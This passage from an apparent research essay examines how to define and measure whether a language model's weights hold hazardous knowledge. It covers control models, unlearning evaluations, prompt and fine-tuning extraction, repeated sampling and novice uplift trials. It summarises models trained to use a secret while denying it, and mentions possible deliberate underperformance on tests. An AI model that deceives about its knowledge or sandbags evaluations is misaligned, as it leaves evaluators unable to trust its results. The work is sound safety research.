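His own solution is to change the theorems. They usually state that if an effective attack on some protocol exists, then so does an effective program for finding collisions. Such a program always exists, so the theorem is worthless. Rogaway would instead have the theorem give an explicit recipe for turning any attack on the protocol into a program that finds collisions. Anyone who can break the protocol can then produce a collision. In the stronger form, they need only be able to use the attack, for instance in a sealed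 device whose workings they don't understand.

Rogaway sets no threshold at which a single function such as SHA-1 counts as secure, and argues that a theory can be useful without specifying which attackers are "reasonable" or which chances of success are "small". A company deciding whether to publish a model does need to specify both. A further problem is that an evaluator of hazardous knowledge has the answer key and can easily write the constant program, which nobody can do for a good hash function.

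#### Large families and new questions

Drawing questions at random from a large relation is like drawing a hash function from a family. If the relation has 100,000 questions and the extractor contains the answers to 1,000 of them, those answers add only one percentage point to its score. Benchmarks are much smaller. WMDP has 3,668 four-option questions, and each answer takes two bits to store, so the whole answer key would fit in 917 bytes.

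It is safer to score the extractor on questions that its designers have not seen and that its fine-tuning data do not answer. The program that recognises the model then fails, because it has no stored answers to print. The control model is still necessary because an extractor may work out the answers to new questions from related facts in its advice.

When the knowledge is a single fact, there are no other questions to hold back. Rewording the question doesn't help, because the constant program can print the same answer every time. An investigator who controls a model's training can test the method by fixing the extractor and then planting a random fact in the model. But the boiling point of a solvent, like SHA-1, is already set and can't be redrawn at random.

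#### Limits on length

Another approach is to make the extractor too short to contain the answer. Schwarzschild and colleagues count a text as memorised if some prompt shorter than the text makes the model reproduce it exactly. Without the length limit, every text would count as memorised, because a prompt can include the text and an instruction to repeat it.

An automated search estimates the length of the shortest prompt. It starts with five random tokens and adjusts them until the model produces the text or the search reaches its step limit. After a success it tries again with one token fewer, and after a failure with five more. On Llama-2-7B-chat, adding two tokens to a request for a famous quote made the model produce a particular quotation. A short prompt still worked after the model was instructed not to give famous quotes. As a check on the method, the search was also run on texts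 that appeared online after the model's training, and it found no such short prompts for them.

A short prompt can also produce a long text that the model works out as it answers. Schwarzschild and colleagues give the example of a request to count from 1 to 1,000, and set such cases aside because they are mainly interested in creative works. Short answers are a bigger problem for hazardous knowledge. If the answer is a temperature two tokens long, a prompt shorter than that could have only one token, which isn't enough to ask the question.

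#### An extractor that someone can produce

Length limits also don't account for how hard a program is to find. *Non-uniform cracks in the concrete* (Bernstein and Lange, 2013) shows how much this matters in cryptography. An early definition of security counted only an attack's running time, so an attack could contain an enormous table of answers without being penalized for its size. A later version added the program's length to its running time. But Bernstein and Lange give strong evidence that several standard systems still have attacks that count as fast by this measure but would take impossibly long to find. They ask why anyone should worry more about an attack that takes 2⁶⁰ steps to run and 2³⁰⁰ to find than about one that takes 2⁷⁰ steps to run and no effort to find.

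One of the two changes Bernstein and Lange recommend is to count an attack only if a small program could print it using limited computing resources. The program must be small because a large one could simply contain the attack. Its resources must be limited because even a very small program can print almost any of these attacks if it has long enough to search. Bernstein and Lange argue that real attackers meet this condition, since people find the attacks and can be treated, for this purpose, as fairly small computers.

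For language models, the budget therefore has to cover the search for an extractor as well as its use. If a team tries a million prompts and keeps the one that scores best against the answer key, that choice can transfer up to 20 bits of information from the key to the prompt, because 2²⁰ is about a million. Those bits count as advice even though nobody typed an answer into the prompt.

The working definition should therefore restrict "some extractor" to one that someone can produce within the budget, including the search for it, before seeing the questions used to score it. When the target is a single fact, the evaluator can't avoid seeing the question first, and should show the extractor to others, who can check whether it already contains the answer.

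### Latent capability

OpenAI researchers came close to this definition in 2021. *Evaluating Large Language Models Trained on Code* (2021) introduced Codex, a model that writes programs. An appendix asks whether Codex writes the best code it can, which requires some way of deciding what it can do. The answer is that a model is capable of a task X if it has the "(possibly latent) capacity" to perform it. Either of two conditions is enough:

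- Someone can get the model to perform X by prompt engineering, by fine-tuning on much less data than pretraining used, by "model surgery", or by another technique that draws on latent capabilities and does not add new ones.
- The model is capable of some other task Y, and it needs to do X in order to do Y.

The researchers tested this by giving Codex 158 programming problems with automated tests. Before each problem they showed it three solved examples, which were either all correct or all subtly wrong. Codex wrote worse code after the faulty examples, and the difference was larger for larger models. Telling it to write correct code helped only a little. Since the same model did better after correct examples, they concluded that it could write better code than it did after faulty ones.

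Beth Barnes, who worked on the paper, also encouraged other researchers in 2021 to look for general ways to determine whether a model "knows" something. Evaluators have since started to use the idea. METR (2024), a nonprofit that tests AI models, aims to measure the abilities that someone could reach with "moderate amounts of elicitation effort", partly because a developer might have adjusted a model to fail a test's particular tasks while leaving most of the underlying ability in place.

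The techniques in the first condition are extractors with different access levels, but the condition has no baseline, and its only budget is "much less data" than pretraining. Schwarzschild and colleagues note that developers typically train language models on trillions of tokens. A thousandth of one trillion is a billion tokens, or roughly 7,500 books, which could teach a model a great deal of biology. Excluding techniques that add new capabilities would solve this problem, but it assumes people can already tell which capabilities are new. According to a footnote in the appendix, its definition of misalignment, which depends on this idea of capability, has "various problems and subtleties".

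In *Excess Description Length of Learning Generalizable Predictors*, Donoway, Joren and colleagues (2026) try to measure the difference between bringing out a capability and teaching one. A model with a latent capability and a model without it can perform identically before fine-tuning, so they measure how quickly the models improve. At each training example, they record how many bits the model would need to encode the correct answer, which is −log₂ of the probability the model assigned to that answer. A probability of 1/4, for example, means two bits. The excess description length is the total number of bits over the first pass through the training data, minus the number the final model would need for the same number of new examples.

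Suppose two models train on 1,000 four-option questions, and both need 2 bits per answer at first and 0.2 bits at the end. One improves abruptly after 10 questions, so its excess is 10 × 1.8 = 18 bits. The other does so after 500, so its excess is 900 bits. Their scores before and after training are the same, but the second model absorbed 50 times as much information from the data, which suggests it had more to learn.

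The method needs no control model, so it is a useful addition to the margin. But the result depends on how the investigator trains the model, and a low figure can be misleading. Donoway and colleagues show that a single example can remove many bits of uncertainty about the rule behind the data. Some of the early improvement may also come from learning the format of the answers.

#### Knowledge that feeds plans but not answers

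The second Codex condition would be convenient for testing hazardous skills, because evaluators could use a harmless task Y in place of a dangerous task X. Critics soon objected that a model's outputs alone can't show that it needs X to do Y. It might do Y in another way, or it might know X only in combination with something else and be unable to separate the two. One reply was that the condition is accurate enough if the concern is whether the model could use X in a plan to outsmart people.

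That reply leads to a harder case. The part of a model that works out X might be connected to the part that makes plans but not to the part that produces answers. Neither prompting nor fine-tuning would then get the model to state X, although X would still affect what it did. People also have knowledge they can act on but can't put into words, even with practice.

*Eliciting Secret Knowledge from Language Models* (2025) describes models that partly resemble this case. The researchers trained three families of models to use a secret while denying that they knew it. For example, one model wrote replies that fitted a female user but denied knowing the user's gender. The researchers then compared techniques by whether they helped a second model guess the secret. In the most effective techniques, the researchers wrote the beginning of a reply and had the model continue it, which requires no access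 to weights or activations. The secret could evidently influence these models' outputs, so the experiment doesn't show that extraction would work on a model whose knowledge couldn't influence its outputs.

The working definition can cover some of these cases through the choice of target relation. If the correct answers are successful plans, a model can show its knowledge by planning well, even if it can't state the facts behind the plan. An extractor with access to activations or weights might also find the facts directly. If nothing within the budget gets the knowledge out in any form, the model lacks it under the definition. This is acceptable when the concern is misuse, because a person with the same budget couldn't get the knowledge either, but it is less acceptable for a model that acts on its own.

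### Why information is not enough

A seemingly simpler definition would ask only whether the weights contain information about the target, even if no one can extract it. *The accumulation of knowledge* (Flint, 2021) considers this idea for physical objects in general, using mutual information, which measures how much learning the state of one thing reduces uncertainty about another. If an object is equally likely to be in any of eight places, finding it takes three yes-or-no questions. A computer memory that records the place makes all three unnecessary, so it has three bits of mutual information with the object's position.

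Flint imagines a shipping container holding a computer that finds an object with its camera and stores the location. Over many runs with the object in different places, an observer would find high mutual information between the computer's memory and the object's position. But light from the object also hits the computer's case and leaves microscopic traces. Those traces could in principle reveal the position just as well, yet it would be odd to say the case knows where the object is. Flint concludes that mutual information is necessary for knowledge but not sufficient, because the information must also be useful and accessible.

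One commenter doubted the example because light from elsewhere also marks the case, and an observer who knows nothing about that light may learn little about the object from the traces. Another preferred to keep mutual information as the basic definition of knowledge and build more complicated kinds from it. On this view, information is accessible relative to a goal if having it makes the goal easier to achieve. Flint liked its simplicity but replied that it would require defining a goal.

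The objection to mutual information is stronger for model weights, because encryption is a clearer example than marks on a case. Suppose a developer encrypts a model's weights with a random 128-bit key and destroys the key. The encrypted file loses at most 128 bits of mutual information with the original weights, because someone could recover the weights by trying every key. Nobody has the computing power to do that, so the file is useless to an attacker, but a definition based on mutual information would still count it as full of hazardous knowledge.

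*When Thoughts Become Memory* (2026) describes a measure from information theory, defined by Xu and colleagues in 2020, of the information that an observer with limited computing power can use. It measures how much the information improves the best predictions available from a given set of prediction methods. The working definition has a similar structure, with extractors in place of prediction methods and correct answers in place of better predictions. The evaluator sets the goal by choosing the target relation, and can choose badly. For example, a relation made up of textbook questions could miss a model that does poorly in exams but is good at finding out why an experiment failed.

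## Separating what the weights hold from what the extractor brings

An extractor without limits could fine-tune a reasonably capable language model on a billion tokens of virology papers, get good answers out of it, and count them as knowledge that the weights already held. By that standard, every such model would possess every kind of hazardous knowledge, and developers could do nothing about it.

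*On Distinguishing Capability Elicitation from Capability Creation in Post-Training* (2026) separates training that makes a model's existing behaviour more likely from training that extends what the model can do. The type of training doesn't show which has happened. Fine-tuning on good enough demonstrations can teach a model behaviour it would never have produced on its own, while reinforcement learning, which rewards a model for good outputs, may only amplify existing behaviour.

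The origin of an answer matters because a developer deciding whether to publish a model needs to know what its particular weights contribute. An attacker who downloads the model can fine-tune it, which is a good reason to let the extractor fine-tune too. But an attacker with a billion tokens of virology papers and the money to train on them could teach some other downloadable model instead, so publishing this one would add little to the danger.

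### Four controls

One control is to limit the information the extractor supplies. For its fine-tuning experiments on unlearned models, *Unlearning or Obfuscating?* (Hu, Fu and colleagues, 2024) assumes that the fine-tuning data give no direct information about the test questions. This rules out copying answers from the data, but a model might still work out an answer from a related passage.

Evaluators can also hold out questions, as Deeb and Roger (2024) do in *Do Unlearning Methods Remove Information from Language Model Weights?* when they retrain a model on some facts and test it on others. The extractor can still benefit from anything the two sets have in common.

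An evaluator can separate the model's knowledge from the extractor's contribution by running the same extractor on a control model that never saw the hazardous material. The ideal control has the same design and training data as the model under test, minus that material, but training one costs about as much as training the original. For biology, models pretrained on filtered data, such as those of O'Brien and colleagues, come close to this ideal. For recent or invented facts, any model that predates them can serve as the control, but this doesn't work for much of virology, which is decades old.

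A control that is too weak makes the margin too large. Vergara-Browne, Patil and colleagues (2026), in *Operationalising the Superficial Alignment Hypothesis via Task Complexity*, adapted a pretrained model, Olmo3-7B, to school mathematics problems and reached 67.6%. With random weights instead of the trained ones, they reached at most 1.1%. This shows that the adaptation couldn't have supplied the ability by itself. But in a test for virology, a control with random weights would fail mainly because it couldn't read English, so the margin would include the ability to read as well as any hazardous knowledge. Even a control that reads well may be slower to learn from documents than the model under test. An evaluator could check for this by teaching both models a harmless subject that is new to them and comparing their progress.

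The remaining control compares what people can do with the model to what they can do without it, because the weights may hold plenty of virology that people could already find with a search engine.

### How much a prompt can carry

Even a prompt can bring information with it. *Existing Large Language Model Unlearning Evaluations Are Inconclusive*, by Zhili Feng, Yixuan Even Xu and colleagues, examines an experiment in which Jakub Łucki and colleagues used an automated search to find a 100-token string to place before every question. The string raised an unlearned model's score on the WMDP biology questions to nearly 55%. This looks like evidence that the knowledge was still in the weights, but the string itself could have supplied some of it.

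Feng and colleagues argue that the 100-token string may itself have contained the recovered answers, and that the experiment therefore can't show where they came from. The model has a vocabulary of about 32,000 tokens, so each token can carry log₂ 32,000, or about 15 bits, and the string can carry about 1,500. The test has just under 1,300 questions, and each answer takes 2 bits to store. They put the information in the recovered answers at 1,300 × 2 × 0.55 = 1,430 bits, which is less than the string can carry.

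The figure of 1,430 bits is too high, because random guessing already scores 25%. A 1,040-bit string could store the answers to 520 of the 1,300 questions, or 40% of the test, and guessing on the other 60% would add 15 points, for a total score of 55%.

Rate-distortion theory, the part of information theory that deals with imperfect copies, gives the true minimum. If the four options are equally likely to be correct and the test-taker gets a fraction *D* of the questions wrong, the number of bits needed per question is

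2 − *H*(*D*) − *D* log₂ 3, where *H*(*D*) = −*D* log₂ *D* − (1 − *D*) log₂(1 − *D*).

For *D* = 0.45, this is 2 − 0.993 − 0.713, or about 0.29 bits, so the whole test needs only about 380 bits. The total is this low because all the answers are encoded together. If a sender and a receiver share a numbered list of roughly 2³⁸⁰ random answer sheets, one sheet will very probably agree with the real key on about 55% of the questions, and the sender only has to transmit its number. A language model has no such list, so a real prompt would need more than this minimum. Still, 100 tokens could carry nearly four times the minimum, which makes the case for possible contamination stronger than Feng and colleagues' own figures do.

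But a prompt with room for the answers doesn't necessarily contain them. Łucki and colleagues searched for their prompt using fewer than ten questions, whose answers amount to at most 18 bits. Storing all those answers would raise the score on the full test by less than one percentage point. On questions the search never used, the prompt can help only by bringing out knowledge in the weights or by exploiting patterns that the questions share.

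The search had one other source of information, the original model, which still had the knowledge. The search favoured strings that made the unlearned model's activations resemble the original's. Access to the original model counts as advice under the working definition, but here too the search could use that model only on its few sample questions.

A bit count is more useful when it shows that a string is too short to account for the score. A string of 25 tokens can carry about 374 bits, slightly too few to encode answers that would score 55% on this test. If such a string produced that score, at least some of the information would have to come from the weights or from the questions themselves.

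### Learning the test instead of the subject

Feng and colleagues also tried to show directly that a prompt can inject knowledge. They fine-tuned a small model, Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct, on the WMDP biology test until it overfitted. They then optimised a prefix on this overfitted copy using seven of the questions. When they gave the prefix to the original model, its score rose from 39.9% to 53.8%.

Some of the increase may well come from injected answers, since the overfitted copy had the test in its weights. But the ordinary model may also have contained more biology knowledge than its original score showed, or the prefix may have steered it towards a pattern in the answers. O'Brien and colleagues found that always picking the longest option scores 46% on this test, which could account for almost half of the increase. To separate these explanations, an evaluator could optimise a second prefix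 on the ordinary model and try both prefixes on the old questions and on new ones. If the prefix from the overfitted copy did better than the second prefix only on the old questions, it had probably carried answers over.

Feng and colleagues' next experiment is closer to a proper control. It uses TOFU, a collection of questions about 200 fictitious authors, and Phi-1.5, a model released before those authors were invented. The researchers wrote ten multiple-choice questions about each author, fine-tuned Phi-1.5 on 100, 200 or 500 of these, and tested it on others. Facts about one invented author shouldn't help with questions about another, yet accuracy on the held-out questions rose significantly.

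Phi-1.5 couldn't have been recovering forgotten knowledge, because it never had that knowledge. It must have picked up regularities in the questions, so a similar improvement in an unlearned model would prove little. Held-out questions are therefore not enough without a control model. The split between training and test questions also matters, because if both sets include questions about the same author, a birthplace in the training set may let the model infer a nationality in the test set.

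Donoway and colleagues propose training a model on random answers as a related check. The model can memorise these answers, but they don't help it with new questions, so its excess description length should stay near zero. If it is well above zero, the supposedly random data must contain some pattern.

#### The format of the answers

The result can also depend on how the model's answers are scored. The standard method takes the most probable answer letter, while another compares the probabilities of the full answer texts. After fine-tuning, unlearned models tended to regain their original accuracy on the biology questions when scored by letter, but not when scored by full text. The difference was clearest for models treated with negative preference optimisation (NPO), which trains a model to make unwanted answers less likely. Feng and colleagues found a similar gap with optimised prompts,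 which scored 53.9% by letter but only 26.3% on the text the model generated.

They conclude that the prompts may raise multiple-choice accuracy without showing that the information is present. The warning is fair, but the low text score doesn't show that the information is absent either. A model may recognise an answer that it can't yet produce, and a different extractor might get it to write the answer.

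The format of the fine-tuning data can also be a kind of advice. Feng and colleagues unlearned one model on multiple-choice questions and another on ordinary documents, then fine-tuned each on both kinds of data. Relearning tended to take fewer examples when the format matched the one used for unlearning. An evaluator who works for the developer knows that format, while an outside attacker may have to guess it.

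Feng and colleagues recommend that evaluators give the extractor a fixed "injection budget", disclose it, and report results for several answer formats. They admit that their measures of injected information are rough, but even a rough figure would let readers compare tests that now differ in ways nobody reports.

### Limiting advice by its length

The adversarial compression ratio of Schwarzschild and colleagues is one such budget. It is the number of tokens in the target text divided by the number in the shortest prompt that produces it. If the shortest prompt for a 20-token sentence has 8 tokens, the ratio is 2.5. A ratio above 1 normally counts as memorisation.

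However, token counts only roughly measure information. An optimised prompt can use any tokens in any order, so 8 tokens can carry about 120 bits. Ordinary English is much more predictable. If a good language model needs 3 bits per token to encode the 20-token sentence, it takes only 60 bits, half of what the prompt could carry. Schwarzschild and colleagues suggest some stricter thresholds, such as the compression achieved on the same text by a control language model that never trained on it.

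The best evidence offered for the simpler threshold is also a comparison with text the models had never seen. The search found no short prompt that produced any of 100 random strings or any of the texts published after training. By contrast, the small model Pythia-1.4B had memorised almost half of a set of famous quotes by this standard.

Feng and colleagues used the ratio to compare versions of Zephyr-7B. The model had to generate the text of the correct answer, and the prompt was a short suffix added to the question. These are the median ratios:

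| Subject | Original model | After RMU | After NPO on biology |
|---|---|---|---|
| Biology | 2.50 | 1.25 | 1.58 |
| Chemistry | 1.67 | 1.67 | 1.57 |

A lower ratio means extraction took a longer suffix relative to the answer. Neither unlearning method targeted chemistry, so chemistry serves as a control within the same model. RMU halved the ratio for biology and left it unchanged for chemistry, which suggests it made biology answers harder to extract without making the model harder to prompt in general. But the median ratio for biology was still above 1, so by the usual standard most of those answers remained extractable.

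The ratio works badly for multiple-choice letters because a letter is a single token, and no prompt can be shorter. Feng and colleagues instead allowed a suffix of a few tokens and counted how often it led to the right letter. Unlearning lowered the success rate slightly when that letter only had to be more probable than the other three, and much more when it had to be the most probable token in the whole vocabulary. But a five-token suffix can carry about 75 bits, specifying a letter takes only 2, and the search is given the right letter as its target. Evaluators should run the same search for a wrong letter. If it succeeds about as often, the suffixes are not evidence of what the weights hold.

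Vergara-Browne and colleagues extend length from prompts to whole programs. They define the information a model contains about a task as the length of the shortest program that reaches a given score without the weights, minus the length of the shortest one that reaches it with them. A program's length includes any prompts, training data or additional weights it uses. They propose applying this measure to unsafe tasks before a developer publishes a model. If the difference is small, publishing the weights doesn't make the task much easier.

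A program of only 4,358 bits (545 bytes) raised the accuracy of the pretrained Olmo3-32B on school mathematics problems from below 30% to 72.2%. Programs can be this short partly because Vergara-Browne and colleagues use the model itself to compress the examples, so text that the model already predicts well takes few bits.

Evaluators still need to test short programs on held-out questions, since 4,358 bits is more than enough to store every answer in the WMDP biology section. The measure also leaves out how hard the program is to find. More seriously, nobody can compute either of the lengths in the definition. Researchers can find short programs that use the weights, but a shorter one may always exist, and they have no good way to estimate the shortest program that doesn't use them. Vergara-Browne and colleagues acknowledge that they therefore can't measure the difference directly. An evaluator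 can calculate a margin between two models, although that measure is less elegant.

### A worked margin

Suppose a developer says that unlearning has removed virology from a model. An evaluator fine-tunes the model on 100 four-option virology questions and tests it on 1,000 others. The evaluator then does exactly the same with a control model that has the same size and training data, minus the virology. The scores are invented for illustration:

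| | Before fine-tuning | After fine-tuning | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model under test | 28% | 58% | 30 points |
| Control model | 27% | 40% | 13 points |

The control gained 13 points from the same questions, by learning some virology or by getting better at the test. Without the control, the full 30-point gain would look like recovered knowledge. The margin is the difference between the final scores, 58 − 40 = 18 percentage points.

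If the evaluator had set the required margin at 20 points, the model would fall just short of possessing the knowledge at this budget, but the result is too close to call. With 1,000 questions per model, the standard error of the difference is about 2.2 points, so a 95% confidence interval runs from roughly 14 to 22. Narrowing it to 2 points on either side would take around 4,600 questions, more than WMDP contains. Giving both models the same questions can help, because differences in difficulty partly cancel out. Several fine-tuning runs are also necessary, since one run may go unusually well or badly.

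The unit of measurement could also change the verdict. After correcting for blind guessing, the share of answers known is 44% for the model under test and 20% for the control. That 24-point margin exceeds a 20-point threshold, but the margin in raw accuracy for the same result falls below it. A rule that sets a threshold has to specify which measure it uses.

### People as the baseline

A control model can show that the weights hold some virology, but not that this knowledge would help anyone do harm. To test that, researchers compare people who have a model with people who have only the internet. In the working definition's terms, the person is part of the extractor and the internet is part of the advice.

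*LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (Zhang, Knight and colleagues, 2026) compared novices with and without language models on tasks that people can complete on a computer. Access to the models raised novices' accuracy from about 5% to over 17%. On a test of practical virology problems, novices with models scored 27.7%, novices without them scored 5.1%, and experts using the internet scored 22.2%. The study had only 57 participants, and ten of them did all the written and multiple-choice tasks.

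The novices often failed to extract what the models knew. On a molecular biology test, novices with access to models scored 25.3%, while models working alone scored 49.2%. A trial with novices can therefore greatly underestimate a model's knowledge. Access to models also gave novices no advantage on a long virology task for which both groups received the key research paper. Those with models scored 53.4% and those without scored 58.2%, a difference that was not significant. Zhang and colleagues suspect that having the paper removed the need to search the literature, though mistakes in the instructions and some refusals by the models also affected this task.

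Laboratory work is a harder test. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) reports a randomised trial with 153 people who had little or no laboratory experience. For eight weeks in the summer of 2025, they worked without guidance on five tasks that together model making a virus from a known genetic sequence. One group had only the internet, while the other could also use the leading models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, with safety classifiers switched off. The staff who judged the results didn't know which group a sample came from.

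The main measure was whether participants completed the three core tasks. Four of the 77 people with models did so (5.2%), as did five of the 76 in the internet group, who had no models (6.6%). This is no evidence that the models helped people finish. The model group did better at growing cells (68.8% succeeded, compared with 55.3% of the internet group), but the difference narrowly missed statistical significance.

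Completion rates this low make the trial's estimates imprecise. Hong and colleagues had planned for success rates of 18.8% without models and 40.4% with them. At the rate they saw in the internet group, they had only about a 36% chance of detecting a doubling in the odds of success. When they pooled the tasks in a later analysis, they estimated that models made success on a typical task 1.4 times as likely, with a 95% range from 0.74 to 2.62. Participants with models also got further through the procedures and did better at 21 of the 22 steps the researchers tracked. The trial makes a very large benefit in 2025 unlikely, but it is compatible with anything from a slight hindrance to a substantial benefit.

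It also can't show by itself why the models helped so little. One explanation is that laboratory work depends on practical skill that text can't convey, and participants in both groups did rate YouTube as more helpful than any single model. In *Why didn’t LLMs uplift novices in the lab?*, Rodriguez, Mak and colleagues (2026) found another cause in the chat transcripts and laboratory notebooks. One task began with choosing the right DNA fragments from a list, which needed no manual skill. The original analysis counted 56 people in the model group as having requested the correct materials, and 12 of them completed the task, implying a 21% success rate at the manual stage. But many had requested several fragments and then used the wrong ones. Only 29 had used a workable combination of fragments and method in their last attempt, so the success rate at the manual stage may have been as high as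 41%.

The models often gave wrong advice and performed badly on poorly written prompts. Rodriguez and colleagues report that 2026 models no longer make several of the mistakes that held participants back. The baseline of what novices can do with the internet alone may still be useful, but the margin Hong and colleagues measured applies to mid-2025 models and could be larger for newer ones.

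## Testing by prompting: behavioural definitions

The participants in that trial accessed the models' knowledge by typing prompts and reading the replies, and most tests of language models work the same way. These tests rely on a behavioural definition of knowledge, so whether a model counts as having the knowledge depends on which prompts the evaluator tries and how often the model has to succeed.

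### Reliable success under some conditions

One wrong answer is weak evidence about what a model can do. As *Data and Evaluation Closed-Loop for Model Capability Enhancement* (2026) notes, the model may have made an unlucky random choice, the question may have been ambiguous, or the grading program may have misread the reply. The paper therefore defines a capability as a stable pattern of performance over groups of similar questions. *The Master Key Hypothesis* (2026) defines a model as having a capability if its average performance over a range of questions and prompts stays significantly above a baseline and small changes of wording make no difference.

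Averaging over prompts makes sense for someone who wants a dependable assistant, but much less sense for someone worried about misuse. Suppose one prompt in 100 gets correct answers every time and the other 99 get refusals. The average is 1%, but an attacker who finds the right prompt gets 100%. In *What is it for a Machine Learning Model to Have a Capability?*, the philosophers Harding and Sharadin describe a definition they call orthodox, which avoids this problem. Under this definition, a model can do a task if it reliably succeeds under at least one set of conditions, which include the prompt and the sampling settings. They think most people who work on machine learning have something like this in mind.

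Under the working definition, the orthodox version is an extractor restricted to prompts and outputs, with no limit on its budget or advice and no baseline. It therefore credits the model with successes that come from the prompt. If a user writes "Whatever I ask, output 57" and then asks for 23 + 34, the model will give the right answer without doing the addition.

### What it means for a model to try

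Harding and Sharadin deal with such cases by adding a qualification. On their account, a model has a capability if, under some conditions, it reliably succeeds whenever it "tries". A model tries to do a task, in their sense, when the best explanation of its output is that the output was directed at that task, which doesn't imply that the model wants anything.

One proposed test changes the input in two ways. If a model is adding when asked "What is 23 + 34?", its answer should change when 23 is changed to 24, but not when the question is reworded as "What is the sum of 23 and 34?" A model told always to output 57 fails the first check, and one told to output a random number between 50 and 60 fails the second, even if it happens to output 57. The evaluator scores only the outputs that pass both checks.

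This is useful for hazardous knowledge because it separates refusal from ignorance. Suppose a model refuses 950 of 1,000 dangerous questions and answers 45 of the other 50 correctly. It succeeds on 4.5% of all the questions but on 90% of those it tries. Harding and Sharadin argue that refusal training mostly changes how often a model tries. They also warn against concluding much from a narrow range of attempts. In the example, the 50 questions the model tried may have been the most harmless ones.

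On both Harding and Sharadin's account and the extractor view, failure under one prompt doesn't show that a model lacks an ability, and lucky successes don't count. The two differ on memorised answers. Harding and Sharadin imagine a man who can tell Ming vases from forgeries only because he has already seen these particular vases with their labels. He can't detect forgeries in general, and a model that recites memorised test answers has no general ability either. That is right for skills, but an attacker who wants facts only needs the model to recite them. A memorised recipe is as dangerous as one the model has worked out, so the extractor view counts both.

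A model that never tries is a harder case for the conditional account. If refusal training worked perfectly, no prompt would produce an attempt, and it would be natural to say that the model had lost the ability, even though it might still be true that it would succeed if it tried. Harding and Sharadin mention a possible repair, which requires that some action leading to success be practically available to the model. They measure availability by the probability of the outputs that would carry out the action. The working definition avoids the difficulty by giving separate verdicts for prompting and fine-tuning. Harding and Sharadin treat a fine-tuned model as a different model, but they accept that success after very little fine-tuning is indirect evidence about the original. They also suggest that the computing power needed for fine-tuning could measure how hard an ability is to elicit, which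 is close to the idea of a budget.

The test for trying can also be fooled. A model that answers every addition problem one too high would pass both checks, because its answer changes when the numbers change and stays the same when only the wording changes. An evaluator would conclude that it tries to add and can't. A model that gave consistently wrong answers about pathogens would look ignorant for the same reason. Harding and Sharadin don't claim that their behavioural test is always adequate, and they say that settling what a model is doing may require looking inside it.

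They argue that a fair comparison gives each model the conditions under which it does best, because a prompt that suits one model can make another perform worse. If an evaluator spends a week perfecting a prompt for the model under test and then uses it unchanged on the control model, the control's score may be too low and the margin too large. It is fairer to treat the week of prompt searching as part of the extractor and repeat it for the control.

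### One attempt and many

Language models usually pick each token at random according to its probability, so the same prompt can produce different answers. Let *p* be the chance that a single attempt is correct. If attempts are independent, the chance of at least one correct answer in *k* attempts is

1 − (1 − *p*)ᵏ.

If each attempt succeeds independently with probability *p* = 1%, the chance of at least one success in *k* = 100 attempts is 1 − 0.99¹⁰⁰, or about 63%. It reaches 95% after 299 attempts. A test with one attempt per question would nearly always record a failure.

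A model's average score on single attempts doesn't determine how well it will do with repeated attempts. For example, one model might have a 1% chance of answering each of 100 questions correctly, while another always answers one question correctly and never answers the other 99. Both average 1% on a single attempt. With 100 attempts per question, the first can be expected to get about 63 questions right at least once, while the second still gets one.

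Wang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *New Skills or Sharper Primitives?*, therefore define capability separately for each problem. They call a problem feasible if the model's chance of solving it is at least 12.5%, which means one success in eight attempts on average. They count it as out of reach if the chance is below about 2.3%. They derive this figure from the "rule of three" in statistics: if *n* attempts all fail, one can be about 95% confident that the chance of success is below 3/*n*, which is about 2.3% for the 128 attempts they use. This cut-off is high for judging misuse, since a problem the model has a 1% chance of solving would count as out of reach.

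The cut-off looks worse for long tasks. Suppose a task has five independent steps and the model gets each one right 30% of the time. Its chance of getting all five right is 0.3⁵, or 0.24%, so Wang and colleagues would class the task as out of reach. Someone who could only attempt the whole task would need about 410 attempts on average, but someone who could check each step before going on to the next would need about 17 attempts at single steps. In Wang and colleagues' experiments with artificial algebra problems, success on whole problems followed the product of the success rates on the steps fairly closely, with correlations between 0.69 and 0.96. A test of a dangerous long task should therefore include an extractor that attempts it one step at a time.

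### Repeated sampling of unlearned models

Tests of unlearned models usually use greedy decoding, which picks the most probable token at each step and so gives the same answer every time. In *Leak@k*, Reisizadeh, Ruan and colleagues (2025) instead sampled 200 answers per question. Their measure, leak@k, is the expected score of the most revealing answer among *k* attempts. When each answer is scored as either right or wrong, leak@k is the chance that at least one of the *k* is right.

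They applied it to TOFU, the collection of questions about invented authors, after several methods had tried to make a small Llama model forget 20 of the 200 authors. An automatic grader judged whether an answer implied the correct one. They also tested a control model trained without those 20 authors:

| Model | 1 attempt | 8 attempts | 128 attempts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before unlearning | 28.8% | 63.5% | 88.6% |
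| Control, never trained on the 20 authors | 16.9% | 38.0% | 62.2% |
| After NPO | 20.6% | 47.6% | 74.5% |
| After BLUR-NPO | 10.9% | 30.7% | 55.2% |
| After RULE-GradDiff | 0.1% | 0.6% | 4.1% |

Reisizadeh and colleagues conclude that almost all existing methods fail to make models truly forget. After NPO, the model's score rises from 20.6% with one attempt per question to 74.5% with 128, but the control's score also rises by 45 points, even though the control has no such knowledge to recover. The control probably guessed some answers, and with 128 attempts per question, a single grading mistake is enough to count as a leak. The NPO model scores 3.7 points above the control with one attempt and 12.3 points above it with 128. This suggests that NPO left some knowledge behind, but much less than the 74.5% score alone suggests. BLUR-NPO, a variant of NPO, scores below the control throughout,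 so these results show no sign of leftover knowledge in that model.

RULE-GradDiff, their own method, has the lowest and strangest scores. It repeatedly samples the model's answers, collects those that reveal the information, and trains the model against them. A model that had never learned about the authors would, like the control, guess right fairly often. A score of 4.1% where the control gets 62.2% suggests that the training taught the model to avoid the right answers, or plausible guesses in general. The method may be excellent for stopping leaks through an interface, but the resulting model doesn't behave like one that lacks the knowledge.

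Sampling settings also affect leakage. One common setting, top-p, restricts each choice to the most probable tokens that together make up a given share of the probability. With the share at 20%, leakage on TOFU hardly grew over 128 attempts, but at 100% it rose steeply. A company can control this setting in its own interface, but not for people who have downloaded the weights.

Repeated sampling works poorly for multiple-choice questions because a model can succeed by guessing. A model that picked one of four letters at random would hit the right one at least once in eight attempts with probability 1 − 0.75⁸, or 90%. Reisizadeh and colleagues found that the accuracy of an RMU-treated model on the WMDP biology questions rose with the number of samples. They had no retrained control for WMDP, so it is unclear how much of the rise came from guessing. Accuracy rose similarly in their free-text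 version of the test, in which another language model graded the answers, and that rise is harder to explain by guessing.

### Measuring memorised text

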